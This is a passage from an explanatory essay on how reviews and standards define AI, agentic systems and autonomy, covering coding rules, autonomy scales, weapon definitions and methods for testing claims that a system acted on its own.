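- Tool selection means that a reasoning module, not a fixed pipeline, chooses an outside model or resource during use.
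- Knowledge integration means that the system retrieves and uses information beyond its original input.

"Partial" means that a system meets the condition only at some stages or within a predefined workflow. For example, PathAgent always runs the same three modules, but the regions of the slide it examines and the number of times it reconsiders vary from case to case. Lu and colleagues coded it "partial", "partial" and "no".

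In their table of 19 systems that people had described as agentic or agent-assisted, the number that count as agents depends on how a reviewer combines the codes. Five systems have a yes on all three dimensions, 15 have at least one yes, and 18 have at least one yes or partial. The remaining system, PathChat, answers questions about pathology images and has a no on every dimension.

Lu and colleagues' test was whether intermediate findings alter at least one of the three operations. Retrieving outside knowledge in a fixed order does not pass this test, so they called MEREDITH a fixed workflow. MEREDITH uses several language-model agents to advise on cancer mutations, and it has the same codes as PRISM and OncoLLM, two programs for matching patients to clinical trials that they listed as non-agentic. They also stressed that "non-agentic" is not a judgement of quality. One of their non-agentic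 examples, a program that screens colon biopsies, had been validated on data from four centres, which is more validation than many of the agents had.

### How El Arab and colleagues coded 28 reports

The most detailed coding rules are in a November 2026 review by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*. They searched five databases, found 847 records including those from other sources, read 91 in full and included 28 reports. A report did not need to describe an agent to be included. It needed an AI-enabled system with a connection to nursing, and the reviewers then checked its description for three features:

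- Several actions: the system carries out a goal-directed sequence of more than one meaningful action.
- Change of course: something the system learns while running alters a later action, task, route, tool, plan or round of revision. A different wording of the reply is not enough.
- Outside action: depending on what happens while it runs, the system uses an external tool or information source, changes its environment, or passes a case on to someone. A search that it makes for every case does not count, and neither does a handoff fixed in advance.

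The reviewers coded "yes" only on explicit evidence. An abstract that merely named a tool or a database did not qualify, because the report had to describe what triggered its use and what happened next. They coded "no" only on positive evidence that the workflow was fixed or lacked the behaviour, and "unclear" if the description was missing, incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. A report satisfied the framework if it had three yeses, fell short if it had any no, and was indeterminate if it had at least one unclear and no noes.

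These rules can separate systems that look alike. A delirium prediction system made up of several agents searched the medical evidence for every patient, so the reviewers marked it "no" for outside action. A chatbot for people with stomach cancer checked each question first and searched only when the check called for it, so they marked it "yes". They could not establish that a prototype that coordinated work in an operating room carried out or handed over anything, so they marked it "indeterminate".

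Of the 28 reports, 13 (46%) met all three conditions, 4 were indeterminate and 11 lacked at least one feature.

| Field | All three features | Indeterminate | At least one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical and operational work | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Education and training | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Information for patients | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Robotics and theoretical simulation | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 11 |

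If all four indeterminate reports qualified, the share would rise from 46% to 61%. Without the five reports on robotics and simulation, none of which involved nurses or patients, it would fall to 9 of 23, or 39%. Only two of the 13 qualifying reports evaluated live work with nurses, and one of those two studied an automated telephone service.

None of the three features requires the system to have learned anything. El Arab and colleagues state that rule-based branching can count as a change of course. One system with all three features advised patients on caring for a long-term drip line. It had 30 scripted dialogue pathways and searched for more information when its confidence was low. A program made only of such scripts could show the same behaviour, but the eligibility rules would exclude it before coding as "conventional software without an AI component". The review does not define an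 AI component, although it defines agentic behaviour precisely.

El Arab and colleagues also tested how much one judgement affected their totals. They had counted the simulated robot movements generated by a robotics system called SeIn as an outside action. When they changed that code to no, the totals became 12, 4 and 12. They describe this test as an illustration that does not capture all the uncertainty in their coding. They had already corrected the classification of two other reports, the stomach cancer chatbot and an emergency triage system, while revising the manuscript.

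Two reviewers coded every report independently and settled their differences by discussion. They kept the original coding sheets but did not calculate how often they had agreed, so the reliability of the coding was not measured. Coding 28 reports for three features required 84 judgements. If the reviewers had disagreed on a tenth of these, about eight would have been in dispute, and changing one was enough to change the total.

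A simple percentage would have helped, although it can flatter the reviewers. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. Alhomoud reports 90% agreement between two reviewers on titles and abstracts, where 30 of 122 records went through. If each reviewer accepted about a quarter of the records at random, they would still agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.625) / 0.375 ≈ 0.73, which is good but less impressive than 90%. Xu and colleagues report 85% agreement on a subset of papers before discussion. These figures cover every reason for excluding a paper, so they do not show how well the reviewers agreed on what counts as AI or an agent.

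### Two systems under four sets of rules

A programmer might write every branch of a symptom checker. If a patient reports chest pain, the software asks about breathlessness, and if the answer is yes, it books an urgent appointment. Otherwise it asks other questions and ends with self-care advice. By contrast, developers might train an image classifier on labelled photographs of skin lesions and then freeze it. Given a photograph, it outputs the probability that the lesion is cancerous.

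The table applies only the part of each rule that concerns the technology and ignores conditions on the subject. For example, Bogner and colleagues would exclude the symptom checker anyway because patients, not clinicians, use it.

| Rule set | Hard-coded symptom checker | Frozen image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harasgama and colleagues, as they applied it: adaptive and autonomous | Out, because it learned nothing | In, because it learned from labelled photographs |
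| Bogner and colleagues: humanlike inference, by rules or from data | In, because it draws conclusions by rules | In, because it draws conclusions from data |
| El Arab and colleagues: three run-time features | In, because it asks several questions, branches on the answers and books only when necessary | Out, because it does one fixed calculation |
| Njei and colleagues: language model with planning, memory and tools | Out, because it has no language model | Out, because it has no language model |

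The four rule sets produce all four possible pairs of verdicts. Harasgama's criterion and El Arab's features give opposite results for both systems. The verdicts also depend on how strictly a reviewer reads each text. Harasgama's printed definition would also exclude the classifier, since it does not learn continually. El Arab's full eligibility rules would exclude the symptom checker because it has no AI component. If its developer added a language model that only rephrased the questions, the symptom checker would be eligible and meet all three conditions, even though the programmer's branches would still decide what it does.

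Some of these differences are harmless, because the reviewers were asking different questions. Harasgama and Bogner asked whether a tool was AI, while El Arab and Njei asked whether a system was agentic. A frozen classifier can be AI without being an agent. But Bogner and Alhomoud both asked whether rule-based decision support is AI, and they answered differently. El Arab and Njei also disagree about whether hand-written rules can make a system agentic.

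Reviews with more than two categories treat the pair in other ways. Under Lu and colleagues' coding, the symptom checker would have dynamic control flow, because each answer changes the next question, and the classifier would get a no on all three dimensions. Li and colleagues, in a separate analysis of six cases, classed a real symptom-triage chatbot from the British company Babylon Health and a group of skin-image models as "boundary" systems, the chatbot with moderate autonomy in its interactions and the image models with low autonomy in their tasks. The boundary category avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but it groups a system that branches with one that does not.

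### What the choice does to the findings

The reviews sometimes disagree about the same system. Njei and colleagues list as an agent a 2024 pathology "clinical copilot" that is almost certainly PathChat, the only system in the pathology table with a no on every dimension. Reviewers can also differ over what a system does before they apply any criterion. Xu and colleagues describe CPathAgent, which examines large tissue images, as a supervisor that forms hypotheses and sends other agents to look more closely. Lu and colleagues describe it as a predefined pipeline and code it partial on control flow and no on the other two dimensions. Adding up the agents in several reviews would therefore include some systems and omit others depending on how each review described them.

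Where a review draws the line affects its conclusions as well as its number of studies. Bogner and colleagues sorted the barriers and aids to adoption reported in nine of their 13 studies under 19 headings, such as planning, staff skills and fit with existing work. Four of the nine studies involved no machine learning. Eight of the headings rest entirely on those four studies, and five of the eight rest on the 2004 blood pressure study alone. If the reviewers had required machine learning, they would have had no findings on planning, teamwork, engaging users or the influence of respected colleagues. Six of the 12 aids concern how a hospital carries out the project, and only one of those six, assessing users' needs, would have remained, supported by a single study.

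Including the older systems was reasonable, since advice about training staff and planning a project probably holds for most hospital software. But the results can mislead a reader who takes them as findings about modern AI. Bogner and colleagues write that AI systems are more complex to install and maintain than other decision support, and they suggest choosing project leaders with experience in informatics. Their source for this suggestion is the study of the blood pressure program. They acknowledge that some of their findings may apply to health software in general.

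How a review treats unclear cases can affect whether it finds any evidence at all. Only two of the ten education reports in the nursing review measured students' learning objectively, and both were indeterminate. Without the indeterminate reports, the review has no objective evidence on whether agentic systems help nursing students learn. Including them adds two studies with favourable results, though El Arab and colleagues consider both designs too weak to credit the AI with the gains. A large trial of a system that interviews patients before they see a specialist also falls outside the 13, because the system lacked at least one feature. Among the trial's 2,138 patients, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the system and 4.41 without it. Under a looser criterion, the trial would count as evidence on whether agents save doctors' time.

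Pooling material from different tiers can hide where a finding comes from. Li and colleagues report that 41 of their 58 sources raise concerns about safety, reliability or invented content. Only 12 sources are in the core tier, so at least 29 of the 41 are about related systems or policy. The figure is good evidence that such concerns are common in the debate on medical AI, but much weaker evidence about agents. Li and colleagues guard against this confusion by describing separately what each tier contributed.

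None of the nine reviews calculated a pooled effect size, but a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one average, would have the same problem. Suppose five trials of trained models cut errors by 12% each and four trials of rule-based systems cut them by 2% each. With equal weights, the average for "AI" is 7.6%, which describes neither group. Another team that excluded the rule-based systems would report 12%. The difference in definitions would then look like a disagreement about whether AI works.

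### Writing a criterion that others can apply

A criterion is usable if someone outside the review team could apply it to the same papers and get nearly the same list. It therefore has to specify what a system must do or how people must have built it. Authors use "AI-enabled" and "agentic" too loosely to meet this requirement. If a criterion includes several features, it must also specify whether a system needs all of them or just one. That choice alone made the difference between 5 agents and 15 in the pathology table.

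It should also give the phase in which the feature must be present and, for features such as memory, whether the information must last beyond the session. Harasgama and colleagues could have avoided most of the difficulty with "continually learn" by stating whether learning before release is enough.

Most of the nine reviews are vague about the evidence they require. El Arab and colleagues set a good example by requiring a description to include both the condition that triggers an action and the action that follows. They also used supplementary files and public code to clarify reports, but did not treat missing code as proof that a feature was missing. Reviewers can use an author's label as a reason to look at a paper more closely, or as the criterion itself in a review of opinions like Alhomoud's.

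Excluding unclear cases, as Harasgama and colleagues did, keeps the list tidy but favours systems whose developers publish details. This may affect commercial products most, and Harasgama and colleagues suspect that their review underrepresents these anyway. Keeping unclear cases as a separate group takes little extra work, and reviewers can then report each main result twice, once with all of them and once with none.

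A review of learned systems might use this wording: "We include a system if at least part of its input-output mapping was fitted to data before the study evaluated it. The paper, its supplement or the developer's documentation must describe the training or name a trained model. Otherwise, we code the system as unclear and report results with and without it." This rule includes the image classifier and ChatGPT, and excludes the symptom checker if its documentation shows that people wrote all the branches. An "AI-driven" dispensing robot with no further description is coded as unclear.

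Reviewers of agents could write: "We include a system if, during use, a trained model chooses at least one later action based on what it has just found. The report must describe the finding and the action." This rule excludes both the symptom checker and the classifier. It would probably also exclude the drip-line adviser if code, rather than the model, set the confidence threshold that triggered a search. El Arab and colleagues included that system because they were interested in behaviour, regardless of what produced it. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the reviewers made.

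Reviewers should also decide whether they are counting papers or systems, because a count of papers can overstate how many different systems exist. El Arab and colleagues counted reports and warned that several came from the same research groups, with one robot system a direct predecessor of another. Njei and colleagues counted three papers on one family of cancer-genomics agents, AI-HOPE, as three of their 43 studies. (Their figures by year add up to 44.)

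El Arab and colleagues recommend that future teams pilot their coding rules and publish how often reviewers agreed before discussion. Two people could start by separately coding a dozen difficult systems, including a hand-written symptom checker, a logistic regression, a language model that searches for every question and one that searches only when it is unsure. Where they disagree, the team can rewrite the rule before screening begins, when a change does not yet affect the results.

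## Whether autonomy requires learning

Several of those reviews included autonomy among their criteria. The word can mean either operational autonomy (working without people) or epistemic autonomy (relying on what the system itself has learned). Only epistemic autonomy requires learning by definition, so people who disagree about whether a device is autonomous may just be using the word differently.

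### A heating timer and a thermostat that learns

Suppose a timer switches a boiler on at 06:00 every day. It can do this for years without anyone touching it, so it has a great deal of operational autonomy. But its owner chose the hour, and the timer takes no readings. If the household starts getting up at 08:00, the timer heats the house two hours too early until someone resets it.

A learning thermostat could record when people get up and switch on at the average time of the last five mornings. If they began getting up at 08:00 instead of 06:00, it would start at 06:00, 06:24, 06:48, 07:12 and 07:36 on the first five mornings, and at 08:00 from the sixth. It would waste six hours of heating before adjusting fully, while a timer left at 06:00 would waste two hours every day. The thermostat's behaviour comes partly from its own record, which gives it some epistemic autonomy.

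Now suppose the thermostat sends each proposed time to the owner's phone and leaves the boiler off until the owner taps "OK". It still works out the time from experience, so its epistemic autonomy is unchanged. It has lost most of its operational autonomy, but it keeps a little because it records the mornings and calculates the proposal unaided.

### Russell and Norvig's case for learning

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) called a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, which is the epistemic sense of the word. They acknowledged in a footnote that people also called a vehicle autonomous if nobody was directly controlling it, and described their own sense as stronger. It is a different sense rather than a stronger one, since the thermostat that waits for approval meets their definition but not the other.

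They had two reasons for preferring it. The first is about who gets credit for intelligent behavior. If a clock's manufacturer somehow knew that the owner would fly to Australia on a certain date, it could build in a mechanism to reset the hands that day. The clock would show the right time, but "the intelligence seems to belong to the clock's designer". The second reason is that built-in assumptions fail when conditions change. A dung beetle plugs its nest with a ball of dung, and if someone takes the ball while the beetle is bringing it to the nest, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

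A system can respond to what it senses without being autonomous. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds the example of the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and checks inside before bringing it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. The wasp notices that the caterpillar has moved but cannot learn that its plan is failing. Russell and Norvig likewise considered a program to have no autonomy at all if it looks up its action in a table covering every possible sequence of inputs.

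Frozen models are hard to classify under this definition. Russell and Norvig treated the beetle's reflexes as built in, even though evolution produced them and nobody designed them. By the same reasoning, a frozen model relies on built-in assumptions in use, because its training is over. It seems more natural to count the training as the model's own experience, because the developers of a language model could not have supplied most of what it learned. But the comparison with the beetle is still useful for judging whether a frozen model will cope with new conditions.

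The argument about credit is weaker for Deep Blue. People supplied its chess knowledge, so it had little epistemic autonomy, but none of them could have found all the moves it used to beat Kasparov. Epistemic autonomy depends on where a system's knowledge came from, not on whether its designers could have done the task themselves.

### Real systems in all four combinations

Since the two kinds of autonomy vary independently, real systems fall into all four combinations.

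| | Relies mostly on what people built in | Relies largely on what it has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Works without people | Airport people movers, anti-personnel mines | Samuel's checkers program while playing itself, Waymo's driverless taxis |
| People act on or approve its output | MYCIN, the early SAGE air defence system | Abstrackr, Fibresolve |

People movers, the shuttles that run between airport terminals on an enclosed track, operate without drivers. Abstrackr learns from every abstract a reviewer marks, but the reviewer decides which studies to include. Autonomy is a matter of degree. A Waymo taxi, for example, can request advice from remote staff in an unusual situation.

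SAGE, an American network dating from the late 1950s, gained operational autonomy without learning. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), it combined radar data into tracks of approaching aircraft and showed its operators which defences were within range. The operators then ordered an interception. Later, SAGE could send updates directly to the weapons without going through a person.

### Autonomy in the EU guidelines

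The European Union's AI Act uses the operational sense. Recital 12 refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and to an ability to operate without human intervention. In paragraphs 14 to 21 of its guidelines, the European Commission describes a range from fully manual systems to systems that run without human involvement. Only systems designed to work solely under full manual control lack the required autonomy. People can also be involved indirectly, through automated controls that let them delegate or supervise.

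This test does not depend on whether a system learns. According to paragraph 19, autonomy concerns a system's ability to interact with its environment, not the choice of a technique such as machine learning. Paragraph 18 gives the example of an expert system that produces a recommendation from a person's input.

Even a pocket calculator seems to pass, because paragraph 18 asks only for an output that nobody controlled manually or "explicitly and exactly specified". Russell and Norvig describe one that finds the square root of x by starting with z = 1 and repeatedly replacing z with

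z − (z² − x) / (2z).

For x = 2, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. The user typed only a 2, and the programmer never wrote down 1.4142.

Poretschkin and Naeven argue that autonomy has only a secondary role in the EU definition. In Russell and Norvig's epistemic sense, autonomy is closely tied to learning from data and nearly repeats the requirement of inference. In the operational sense of automation, conventional software has it too, so it cannot separate AI from other programs. Poretschkin and Naeven say paragraph 18 could be read in the epistemic sense if "exactly specified by a human" is taken to exclude every system that follows rules written solely by people. But the Commission's expert system follows such rules, and the Commission counts it as autonomous. The operational reading therefore fits the text better, and on that reading their conclusion holds.

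This does not mean the legislators should have left autonomy out. Under paragraph 21, the level of autonomy matters when a provider decides on human oversight and other safeguards, especially for high-risk uses. A credit score that automatically rejects an application needs different safeguards from one that a loan officer reads first, whether or not a trained model produced either score.

### The SAE scale for driving

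*J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, contains the best-known autonomy scale. Its levels run from 0 to 5 and measure how a person and a system divide the work of driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 it does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 system is also limited to certain conditions, but it can bring the car to a safe stop after a failure, so no person has to be ready to take over. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could.

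A level of automation means little without the conditions under which the system operates, which SAE International calls the operational design domain. Airport people movers have been at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else off their track. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather has a harder job, despite its lower level.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous". Researchers in robotics and AI had used it for systems that can make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but it gradually became a synonym for "automated". Some people now apply it only to Level 5 and others to every level, while some American state laws apply it from about Level 3. The word also leaves unclear whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles. SAE International prefers "cooperative" for cars that do. In law, autonomy means self-government,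 but even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and their users' commands.

SAE International's levels of driving automation describe what a manufacturer intended, because SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level. A Level 4 prototype remains at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. If the person responsible for taking over from a Level 3 system falls asleep, the system stays at Level 3.

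A hard-coded system can reach Level 4, as the people movers did, and the definition of Level 5 does not require learning. In practice, though, learning may well be necessary for Level 5, because nobody has come close to writing rules for every road and every kind of weather.

### Scales for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. Its five levels are based on the user's role, which changes from operator at Level 1 to collaborator, consultant, approver and, at Level 5, observer.

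Their running example uses the same model, tools and request at every level. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser. At Level 2 the user and the agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At Level 3 the agent plans and does the work but asks the user what the report should look like. At Level 4 it picks a format and asks only for confirmation. At Level 5 it delivers the finished report, and until then the user can only read the activity log or switch the agent off.

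Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but does sums unsupervised all day has low agency and high autonomy. They define agents as containing at least one AI model, so their scale excludes programs without one. But software does not need to learn for its user to act as an observer, the user's role at the highest level. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the five levels for public administration and illustrate the highest with automated compliance checks, where a supervisor reviews only the exceptions. A programmer could write many such checks as fixed rules.

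Feng and colleagues want to treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, but the method they suggest for finding an agent's level partly measures capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, then gets more and more help until it succeeds often enough. If two agents have the same design and differ only in the quality of their models, the weaker one needs more help and gets a lower level.

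Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE levels to classify systems by how many of their tasks they can perform without their principal, the person or system they act for. At A.0 the system depends entirely on its principal. At A.1 it automates a single task, at A.3 it does most tasks but needs input on critical matters, and at A.5 it does all of them without oversight or control. They consider A.5 undesirable unless people limit what the system can do, contain its effects and align it robustly with what they want.

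The result depends on how an assessor counts the tasks. A heating timer does its one task without oversight, so it could be at A.5. But if the task is to keep the house comfortable, which includes setting the temperature and adapting to the weather, the timer automates only one part and is at A.1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the complexity of a system's goals separately, which would keep the timer's overall profile modest. They also suggest that agents that only carry out predefined workflows may need little oversight. Robodebt is a reason for caution about this, because its steps were predefined but its formula was wrong.

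### Capability and permission

Some scales combine what a system can do with what people allow it to do. The ExxonMobil paper *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates the two separately. It compares an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval.

The permission scale runs from A1 to A5. At A1 a person calls the agent for one task at a time, and at A2 the agent only gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, and people must be able to approve, reverse or mitigate what it does. At A4 people set goals and limits in advance without supervising each step, and at A5 they set only policies. The capability scale runs from recognising patterns at C1 to running an entire operation at C5, including planning, monitoring and adaptation.

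An organisation first assesses capability, which limits the permission levels it can consider. It then picks a level based on the risk, whether people can undo the agent's actions, and who will answer for mistakes. For example, a coding agent's changes to a shared code repository are usually reversible, but commands to a chemical plant are not. Zheng and colleagues applied the method to a data engineering agent used at their company. They rated its capability highly but deliberately kept it at a lower permission level. They expect most agents to stay between A1 and A3.

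This is the only one of the four scales whose top level depends on something close to learning, since A5 requires C5 and C5 includes adaptation. A hard-coded system would reach A5 only if its programmers had foreseen the changes it must adapt to. Limiting autonomy by capability also conflicts with the paper's remark that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope. Airport people movers have that kind of freedom, but their modest reasoning ability would probably keep them well below A5.

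| Scale | What it measures | Could a hard-coded system reach the top? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE International | Who does the driving, and in what conditions | Not excluded, but very unlikely at Level 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | It could work with the user as an observer, but the scale covers only systems with an AI model |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The share of tasks done without the principal | Yes, if it has few tasks |
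| Zheng and colleagues | Permission, within a limit set by capability | Only if its programmers foresaw what it must adapt to |

### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The definitions from the United States, the United Kingdom and the International Committee of the Red Cross cover very different weapons.

The American definition comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action from an operator. Weapons that an operator supervises and can override also count. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, notes that the 2012 wording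 was the same except that it had "human" before "operator".

A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the operator may also select a "specific target group", and that it is unclear how broad such a group can be. A drone whose software recognises a particular formation might count as semi-autonomous even though no person selected the individual targets.

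The case for the American definition is that it suits the directive's purpose. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", and listed human error, coding errors and cyberattacks among their causes. Such failures can happen whether programmers wrote the targeting software by hand or trained it. The directive doesn't apply to mines, however.

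The UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomy much more strictly in its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, published in 2011 and revised in 2017. An autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry called a system automated if it responded to its sensors by following predefined rules, because anyone who knew the rules could predict its output. This reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that, in the ministry's view, did not yet exist, and excluded defensive weapons already in service.

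The UK definition comes closest to Russell and Norvig's sense because it requires more than following rules, although the extra requirement is understanding, not learning. Its argument about prediction is weak for complicated systems such as Deep Blue, whose engineers could not always predict its moves. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with those of other governments, and by 2023 the ministry was working without an operational definition. A ban based on the 2017 wording would have covered no weapon that existed then. It would cover more now, because language models can turn a loosely worded instruction into a plan.

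The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when information from its sensors matches a general "target profile", such as a weight or the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon may be technically rudimentary and need not use AI. ICRC (2026) repeated the definition in March and attributed it to many states as well.

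A pressure mine meets this definition even though it follows a single mechanical rule. It explodes when the load on it exceeds a threshold, and nobody chooses who steps on it. The ICRC includes mines because their users, like those of other autonomous weapons, do not know exactly whom or what they will strike, or when and where, and so cannot easily judge whether the strike will be lawful. The definition excludes weapons that are automatic only in navigating or in locking on to a chosen target. It also excludes software that recommends targets to an officer, however much that software has learned.

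| Weapon | United States | UK doctrine of 2017 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Outside the directive | Automated | Autonomous |
| Ship's gun that detects and fires on incoming missiles by itself | Autonomous, even with a supervisor | Automated | Autonomous |
| Missile that homes in on a target its operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Not autonomous |
| Drone that works out from a commander's aim what to attack, and attacks it | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

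The ICRC does not propose a single rule for all autonomous weapons, a category that contains both mines and missile defences. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, ICRC adviser Neil Davison recommends banning weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and restricting the rest. Learning becomes relevant at this stage, as a reason for a stricter rule. A weapon that learns new targets during use would be banned, and perhaps so would any weapon controlled by machine learning, because its user could not be reasonably certain that an attack would be lawful.

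## How to test a claim that a system acted on its own

Scales of autonomy describe what designers intend a system to do or what its operators allow, but a claim that a system acted on its own is about a result that already exists. Testing the claim therefore requires looking for other sources of that result. Programmers may have fixed the decisive steps in code, people may have made the important choices during the work, or the answer may already have been in the material the system received.

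Suppose an email agent warns its owner that an invoice is fraudulent because the supplier's bank details have changed, and the agent's vendor announces that it caught the fraud on its own. The vendor's programmers might have written a check that compares the bank details on each invoice with those on the supplier's previous one. The owner might have typed "Does anything look odd about this supplier?" a minute before the warning. Or the supplier might have emailed the owner about false invoices in its name. The warning is equally useful in all these cases, but the vendor's claim needs correcting.

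### Evidence that separates the explanations

An investigator can check for fixed steps by following the code path, the sequence of instructions that ran on the occasion in question. A good trace shows whether the code or the model's output selected each step. If the code compares bank details on every invoice, the programmers deserve the credit for the warning. If the model read the invoice, requested the supplier's earlier ones and compared them, the trace supports the vendor's claim.

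The surrounding software can matter even when the model selects the steps. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes how staff raised Claude's performance well above its baseline by building a harness and a set of design instructions. Saying "the model built the application" in such a case is accurate about the individual steps but leaves out work that made them possible.

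A complete log of human input shows which choices people made. It should include prompts, corrections, approvals, restarts, edits to the output, and decisions about which output to keep. Even one missing message can contain a hint that affected the result. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* links to the initial prompt for one protein design campaign with little human involvement. It also describes a chemistry task in which Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw files and a two-sentence prompt. The model put the purity of a compound at 96.4%, and the laboratory's own analysis had put it at 96.33%. This description shows how little people typed, but a reader would also need to check whether the raw files contained any of the laboratory's conclusions.

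Repeated runs show how much depends on luck and on people picking the best attempt. If an agent finds the fraud with probability p in each run, the chance of at least one success in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that catches a fraud in 15% of runs has a 96% chance of catching it at least once in twenty independent runs, so a vendor who demonstrates only the best of twenty will almost always have a success to show. Repetition exposes mistakes that a single run can hide. Anthropic's *agents in biology* warns that taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, or missing records because of inconsistent labels, can invalidate a finding. But a high success rate does not prove autonomy, because a hard-coded check would also succeed in all twenty runs.

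Changing the environment can help an investigator test whether a result came from fixed steps or from an answer already supplied. The investigator could delete the supplier's warning message and run the agent again. If the agent no longer notices anything, the message was probably the source. The investigator could also leave the bank details alone and change one letter of the sender's address, which a comparison of bank details would miss. This applies the idea behind the formal adaptation test for thermostats to a single result. If the suspected answer is in the model's training data, the investigator cannot simply delete it and needs a case that did not exist when the developer trained the model.

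The remaining comparison replaces the model with fixed rules and keeps everything else the same. Suppose a tester prepares 50 mailboxes in which a fraudster has changed the bank details, and another 50 in which only the sender's address is false. The agent catches 41 frauds in the first group and 33 in the second. A one-line rule that compares bank details catches 40 in the first group and none in the second. The model therefore adds almost nothing in the first group, but that rule cannot explain its result in the second. Someone has to write the rule before seeing the cases, because a programmer who has seen them can write a rule to fit almost any success.

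If the agent and the rule tie, the task did not require more than a script. The result is therefore poor evidence of the agent's own judgement, but it doesn't show that the agent followed a script.

### A telephone service that nurses checked

Kini and colleagues studied the automated telephone service that met all three run-time conditions in the nursing review. The service calls patients before a medical procedure, and El Arab and colleagues report that it made 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients. It delivered staff-approved instructions, collected answers, redialled when nobody picked up and passed on concerns that met set conditions. A registered nurse had to review and sign off every call.

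A claim that "AI prepared 1,431 patients for their procedures by itself" would run together three kinds of decision.

| Where the decision came from | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Written in advance | The approved instructions, the ban on medication advice, the requirement for a nurse's review |
| Settled while the system ran | Whether to call again, and whether a patient's answer should go to a nurse as a concern |
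| Made by a person | Whether to sign off the call, and what to do about any concern |

Only the middle row could support an autonomy claim, and even that row does not show that a model made the decisions. Software can redial by following a rule to try again if nobody answers. It could use a list of keywords to pass on concerns, much as Foyer's list labelled email, and the nursing review's run-time conditions allow for such rules.

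Because nurses reviewed every call, the study also cannot show how patients would have fared without that review. In the study's second phase, 24 of 800 calls (3.0%) had some kind of reliability problem, and 21 (2.6%) had a technical error. Chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 2.0% to 4.4% for the first figure. These rates don't measure how many of the mistakes would have harmed someone if a nurse had not been there to catch them.

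The claim about saved time is weaker. Kini and colleagues estimated that nurses spent 8.9 minutes on each patient with the system, including reading transcripts and calling people back. They compared this with the 20 minutes that nurses said the work usually took. They calculated the 8.9 minutes from the times at which nurses signed reports, leaving out gaps of 40 minutes or more. If a nurse signs reports at 9:00, 9:08, 9:18 and 10:03, the gaps are 8, 10 and 45 minutes. The average is 9 minutes without the longest gap and 21 with it. That gap could be a break or a difficult call to a worried patient. The study also had no comparison group that received ordinary calls over the same period.

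The study therefore supports, at most, the claim that an automated telephone service delivered approved instructions and gathered answers in 1,606 calls, and referred some concerns to nurses, while a nurse checked every call. This is more useful than a claim of autonomy to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, because it shows that the hospital would need to budget for nurses.

A further test would take little extra work because the nurses have already reviewed the calls. Researchers could run the recorded answers through a keyword list they had written beforehand and compare its referrals with the system's. If the two agreed almost everywhere, the hospital could use the list. If the system caught concerns the list missed, and the nurses agreed they were real, that would be some evidence that the model mattered. Replaying recorded answers cannot show whether different questions would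 have drawn out different concerns, so a fuller test would need new calls.

### The dispute over the CRISPR-like enzyme system

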